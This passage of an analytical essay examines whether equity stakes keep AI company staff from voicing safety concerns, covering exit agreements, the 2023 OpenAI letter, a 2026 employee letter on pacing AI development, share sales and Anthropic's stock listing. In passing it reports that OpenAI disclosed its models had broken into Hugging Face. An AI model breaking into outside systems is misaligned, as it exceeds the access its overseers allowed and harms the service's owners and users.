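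If the founders keep the promise, each personally loses only 20 cents for every dollar their shares fall, and charities lose the rest. That weakens a founder's selfish reason to resist a slowdown, though 20% of a $20 billion stake is still $4 billion. The promise is also easy to break. Anthropic described it in its prospectus as "revocable and not legally binding", according to *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026). Until the shares change hands, a founder who made a costly safety decision would be giving up money he could still choose to keep.

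KSL reported that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit last year so they would not personally profit from it. An employee could in principle do something similar with her vested shares after her lock-up ends, and then speak with less money at risk.

About half of the rest of the staff take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). At least 50 current and former employees have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income throughout their careers. Even if all 50 still worked there, they would make up under 1% of the present headcount. These figures make it less likely that most staff care only about getting rich, but they don't show how staff would weigh a large gift to charity against a warning that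 might shrink it.

### Who is missing from the testimony

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI had left in the preceding months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Far fewer of them have talked publicly about their equity. This is partly because the exit agreement forbade signatories even to mention that the agreement existed, so anyone whose silence OpenAI had bought could not say so without breaking it. OpenAI later gave up enforcing those agreements, but people who had kept quiet for money might still prefer not to admit it.

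People who gave up money have a good reason to mention it, because the sacrifice makes their warnings more believable and can earn them admiration. On LessWrong, simeon_c wrote that Kokotajlo's 85% figure had spread widely and made him "a bit of a heroic figure" on Twitter. Kokotajlo gave the figure only because someone had asked, and the admiration doesn't make his account untrue. But these incentives mean the public hears much more about people who resisted the money than about people who didn't.

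Former staff who resisted the financial pressure to stay silent probably differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Kokotajlo could tell strangers not to worry about his family. Someone with debts or dependent relatives might have shared his fears about OpenAI and still signed the non-disparagement agreement. Coxon had OpenAI equity when he gave up his Anthropic equity, so his case can't show what a researcher with no other shares would have done two months before her shares began to vest.

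Some former staff also name reasons for silence other than money. Kokotajlo and Saunders both told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without the exit agreement. Coxon told his Stanford audience that he was not sure he should have left, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. An employee who reasons this way may avoid criticising her company in public to keep her influence inside it. Her shares would give her another reason to stay, and she might find it hard to tell which mattered more.

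Fear of dismissal is another reason to stay silent. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi summarised Aschenbrenner's account, which said he had refused to sign the letter from OpenAI staff demanding that the board resign. Zvi stressed that this was only one side of the story, and that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week. A colleague who believed the account might become more careful about what she said, even if she had little equity.

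Even people who speak honestly about their motives may be wrong about them. In the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, the buyers' agents hardly noticed how far their role had skewed their estimates. A former employee who says her shares never influenced her could be making the same mistake, as could one who blames money for a silence that had more to do with loyalty. The former OpenAI researcher who told Fortune he tried not to think about his locked-up equity may have been more honest than most, since he admitted that it took some effort.

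An anonymous survey could reach people who have never spoken publicly. Anthropic's staff have answered polls about AI, including one in which 58% expected the company's model Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027, according to Zvi's *AI #191*. A similar poll could ask whether they had ever held back a safety concern, whom they had kept it from, and what they thought they would lose by voicing it. It would still miss people whose shares had kept them from becoming worried, because they could truthfully answer that they had nothing to hold back.

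## What AI staff have done together when money was at stake

Few former staff have described their own motives, and those who have may differ from the colleagues who said nothing. On a few occasions, hundreds of AI employees have acted together, or made the same kind of financial decision at the same time, while their equity was at stake. These cases are better evidence of how a typical employee behaves, though they offer less evidence of why.

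### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and their job was to put its public mission ahead of profit. On Monday more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They wrote that they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care", and that if the directors refused, they might follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised jobs for everyone. Altman was chief executive again within days.

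OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake that weekend. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the letter that they were in the middle of a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion and was due to end in early December. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase, had not yet wired the money. A person who knew about the plans said the sale could be in jeopardy if Altman didn't return. Some investors were considering valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, seemingly to pressure the board.

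If shares influence what staff support, OpenAI employees who expected to sell theirs within weeks should have backed whoever could save the sale, and nearly all of them did. They had also accepted an obligation to put OpenAI's founding charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", as Fortune (2023) noted later that week.

Some of those involved did give money as a motive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, told an interviewer that staff heard early on that either Altman would return with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She said some went along because they were "about to make a lot of money from this upcoming tender offer", and others because they loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. The transcript is in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former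 board member*. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former employees told Business Insider they had not wanted to work at Microsoft, partly because of its culture and partly because they might lose money. Wccftech reported that one former employee called the threat to move a bluff and that others had felt pressure to sign.

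OpenAI's leaders gave more flattering reasons. In a conversation at Davos reported by Fortune (2024), Altman praised the team's commitment to the mission. Anna Makanju, a vice president, said employees had believed that his return was the "right thing". Toner also stressed fear. She said that people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics did not dare to object once their colleagues began calling for him to come back. All three had an interest in their explanations. Altman would prefer his staff to be loyal rather than afraid, and Toner, whom the staff rejected, would prefer to blame their greed or fear rather than her own handling of the dismissal.

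The number of signatures can't show whether employees signed for money or out of loyalty, because almost everybody signed. OpenAI later put the proportion at over 95%, which leaves fewer than 40 people who didn't. Nobody has published how much equity those people held. Comparing employees who were about to sell shares with recent recruits who had no vested shares could help separate the two motives, but both groups must have signed in large numbers.

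The near-unanimous signatures may also exaggerate how much staff agreed. An employee who sided with the board might have heard on Monday morning that 500 colleagues had threatened to leave. Without them the company would be worth little, whether or not she signed. If she didn't sign and Altman returned, she would be one of the few who had not supported him. Both her shares and her fear of retaliation gave her a reason to sign, even if loyalty had moved the first few hundred.

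It is also unclear whether the dispute was about risk. People with knowledge of the matter said Altman had clashed with directors over how quickly to develop AI and how to limit its harms. Toner said the directors dismissed him because they could no longer believe what he told them, including about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the reason. The directors had told almost nobody in advance, and the dismissal surprised the staff. An employee could therefore have signed without holding back any worry about AI, perhaps because she knew Altman better than the board and trusted him more.

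A few executives come closer to withholding a concern. Toner said that two of them told the board in October that they couldn't trust Altman and that he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence. They sent screenshots as evidence. Toner said they later tried to play this down. They may have been protecting their shares, but they also had to work for Altman again.

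Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, cites the revolt as a sign that AI staff have the power to make their companies safer. They are hard to replace, so a threat to leave together is very effective. But in 2023 they used that power against the directors whose job was to restrain the company. If their shares were part of the reason, employees with larger stakes might do so again.

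### The 2026 letter on slowing AI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. By 30 July, more than 1,200 people had signed.

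Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares, so many signatories were months away from being able to sell shares worth a fortune. A strong form of the claim about shares is that people in that position won't publicly support anything that could slow AI down. If that is true, there should be few signatures, most of them anonymous, and the fewest should come from Anthropic, whose staff have so much money in a single company that earns all its revenue from AI.

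In a document also called *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list of signatories that evening. It breaks down as follows:

| Employer | Signatories | Proportion of all signatories | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 128 (24%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 58 (18%) |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 67 (35%) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 11 (18%) |
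| Other firms | 18 | 2% | 3 (17%) |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% | 267 (24%) |

The strong form of the claim is therefore wrong. Nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic, and three quarters of them gave their names. Some went much further in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned AI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development". A ban would probably destroy most of the value of OpenAI's shares.

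### Why signing was cheap

A weaker form of the claim still holds, because people risked very little by signing this letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause dangerous work, so an employee there who signed was agreeing with her chief executive and had little risk of being dismissed for it.

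The price effect was tiny too. Suppose the letter raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point and every signature contributed equally. Lena has a $20 million stake and expects a slowdown to cut the share price by 10%, so signing would cost her about $18 on average. She values a slowdown at $40 million, so her signature would be worth about $350 to her. She would sign, even though the risk of forfeiture kept her from publishing her own warning.

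The signatories also asked governments to act on every company at once. A slowdown that bound all of them would hurt Anthropic's shareholders less than a slowdown by Anthropic alone, because its customers couldn't move to a faster rival. It might still hurt shareholders, though. When Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, shares of chip makers and of one of OpenAI's largest investors fell sharply. But the signatories in July asked only for the means to slow down later, if necessary.

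In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi admired how the letter separated preparing to act from acting now, used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the full threat to human survival. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the danger was. This helped the organisers collect names, but some people signed a letter milder than their own views. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic signed in July and wrote in September that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

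The people who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn faced a much harder choice because they were criticising their own employers, and most of those still employed signed anonymously. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought the 2024 letter would damage trust between colleagues, signed the 2026 letter by name. So did William Saunders, who had once accepted OpenAI's exit agreement to keep the right to sell his shares and now works at Anthropic. Loyalty and fear of dismissal could explain the difference between the letters at least as well as shares could, because a letter that the company supports removes all three reasons for silence.

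Belief in the mission also explains the 2026 letter well. Its signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which nobody was willing to stop alone. An employee who believes this can call for a collective slowdown and keep working with a clear conscience. Motivated reasoning could make this convenient belief more attractive to someone with a large stake, but many people without shares in any AI company also hold it, apparently including Zvi.

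### Those who didn't sign, and those who hid their names

The 533 signatories from Anthropic were about a tenth of its staff, based on a headcount of 5,300 at the end of September. The rest may have disagreed, not heard about the letter in time, or thought it was none of their business. Some may have kept quiet to protect their shares, but that would be odd, since the chief executive's name was near the top of the list. The proportion is harder to interpret at Google and Meta, where most employees don't work on advanced AI.

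Comparing the companies doesn't test the claim any better. Anthropic's staff signed in the largest numbers even though they had the most to lose. But Anthropic has long recruited people who worry about AI, and that worry could have outweighed any pressure from their shares to stay silent. To detect such an effect, a researcher would need to compare each signatory's stake with the stakes of colleagues in the same job who did not sign.

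Anonymity is slightly better evidence. Google's signatories hid their names at the highest rate, 35% compared with 24% at Anthropic, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet Google's staff have the least reason to fear for their shares, whose value depends mostly on advertising. Google had not endorsed the letter and told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely, whereas Anthropic publicly welcomed the letter. People seem to have hidden their names more often where they were less sure of their employer's approval.

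Meta doesn't fit this explanation. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that the company declined to comment (Gold, 2026), yet only 18% of its signatories were anonymous. But Meta had 62 signatories, so a few people could have changed that figure considerably. Meta's chief AI scientist had also signed by name, which may have reassured other signatories.

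Signing anonymously protects employees from retaliation but not from the effect on the share price. The 128 anonymous signatories at Anthropic may have feared retaliation, even though their chief executive also signed, or they may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

A letter asking Anthropic to delay its next model regardless of what its rivals did would be a much stronger test of the claim. It would put the signatories in conflict with their managers and, if it worked, lower the value of their shares while a competitor's rose. If hundreds of staff signed it under their own names, it would be hard to argue that shares kept many of them quiet.

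### The shares that Anthropic's staff kept

Anthropic's staff sold $4.66 billion of shares in early 2026. Between 7% and 22% of the money on offer went unspent, apparently because some employees preferred to keep their shares. At $25.91 a share, an employee who kept 100,000 shares turned down about $2.6 million in cash.

These employees kept their shares, which might seem to show that they had no hidden fears. The claim that shares give staff a reason to stay silent doesn't firmly imply that frightened staff would sell, but if most of them privately expected disaster and were quiet only for the money, one might expect a rush to sell.

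That reasoning fails for the danger that worries AI staff most, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would make cash as worthless as shares. Let x be the chance of such a catastrophe, T the price in the tender offer and P the price an employee expects to get later if there is no catastrophe. Her choice is then between

selling: (1 − x)·T

keeping: (1 − x)·P

The chance of catastrophe reduces both by the same proportion, so she does better to keep her shares whenever P is higher than T, whether x is 1% or 50%. Bankers who expected house prices to crash had a reason not to buy a second home, so their home purchases were good evidence of what they believed. An employee who expects extinction has no similar reason to sell her shares.

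Fear of a slowdown could have led her to sell, but only if she expected a very large fall in the share price. If she had correctly guessed that the shares would list at $83, even a slowdown certain to halve that price would have left them worth $41.50, more than the $25.91 she could get by selling. If she feared an accident that would ruin only Anthropic, selling would have been the better bet only if the chance of that accident was above 69%.

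An employee's decision to sell her shares would reveal some worry if she expected the world to end soon and wanted to enjoy the money first. She might also sell because she needed a house or feared having all her savings in one company. The unsold shares show that some employees were confident about the price, but those employees could still have been withholding a serious concern.

Keeping the shares gave the employee more money to lose by speaking later. Her 100,000 shares, which she could have sold for $2.6 million, were worth $8.3 million at the listing, so a warning that lowered the share price by a given percentage would have cost her more. A colleague who had sold the same number in the spring would have had $2.6 million that no warning could reduce. If Anthropic let researchers see who sold, they could check whether the sellers were more outspoken that autumn.

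### Since Anthropic's listing

Journalists have been watching for departures since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That morning, Palazzolo called the listing's effect on staff the big question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Any exodus would probably come later, since most staff equity is still unvested or locked up. If shares do keep people in their jobs and quiet, resignations and public warnings should rise after the annual results in early 2027, when the next stage of the lock-up ends.

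The listing may also make it easier to measure how shares affect employees. In 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), Andrew Benson of Hill said that joining early mattered more for an employee's wealth than seniority. He said a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 probably has a much larger stake than an executive who joined in 2026. Two people doing the same job can therefore have very different amounts at risk. But early recruits also tended to come from the AI safety community, so a researcher would have to allow for how worried they already were about AI when they joined.

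The most visible criticism on the day of the listing came from outside the company. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Coxon, who no longer worked at Anthropic, spoke to them. The staff who told Axios about unreleased models within days of the listing did so anonymously, which fits fear of dismissal better than the price effect.

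The share price also gave staff little reason to think that criticism would ruin them. Anthropic's shares fell to $81.28 before trading on the morning Axios published its report, but on Monday 30 November they closed at around $105, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*. The rise added more than $2 million to a stake of 100,000 shares. Any lasting damage from the anonymous warnings was too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. An employee could conclude that speaking out would hurt her shares less than she had feared, though she might also conclude that investors don't listen.

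Outside experts have begun to ask whether the new wealth will affect safety decisions. NPR quoted Roberto Tallarita, who expects investors to put pressure on the company, and Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute. Kreps expected the sudden riches to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Both made their predictions two days after the listing, and neither described a decision that money had already changed.

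Amodei answered such doubts on the day of the listing by promising that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and argued that the money it had raised would strengthen its resolve. The same day he told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported this alongside a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already given up revenue for its mission and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

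Anthropic's staff may one day have to vote on whether to keep the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of the voting shares back them. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's could help dissolve the trust by voting and keep their jobs. If Anthropic published the votes by size of stake, it would show whether employees with larger stakes voted differently. The OpenAI letter couldn't show this because almost everyone signed it.
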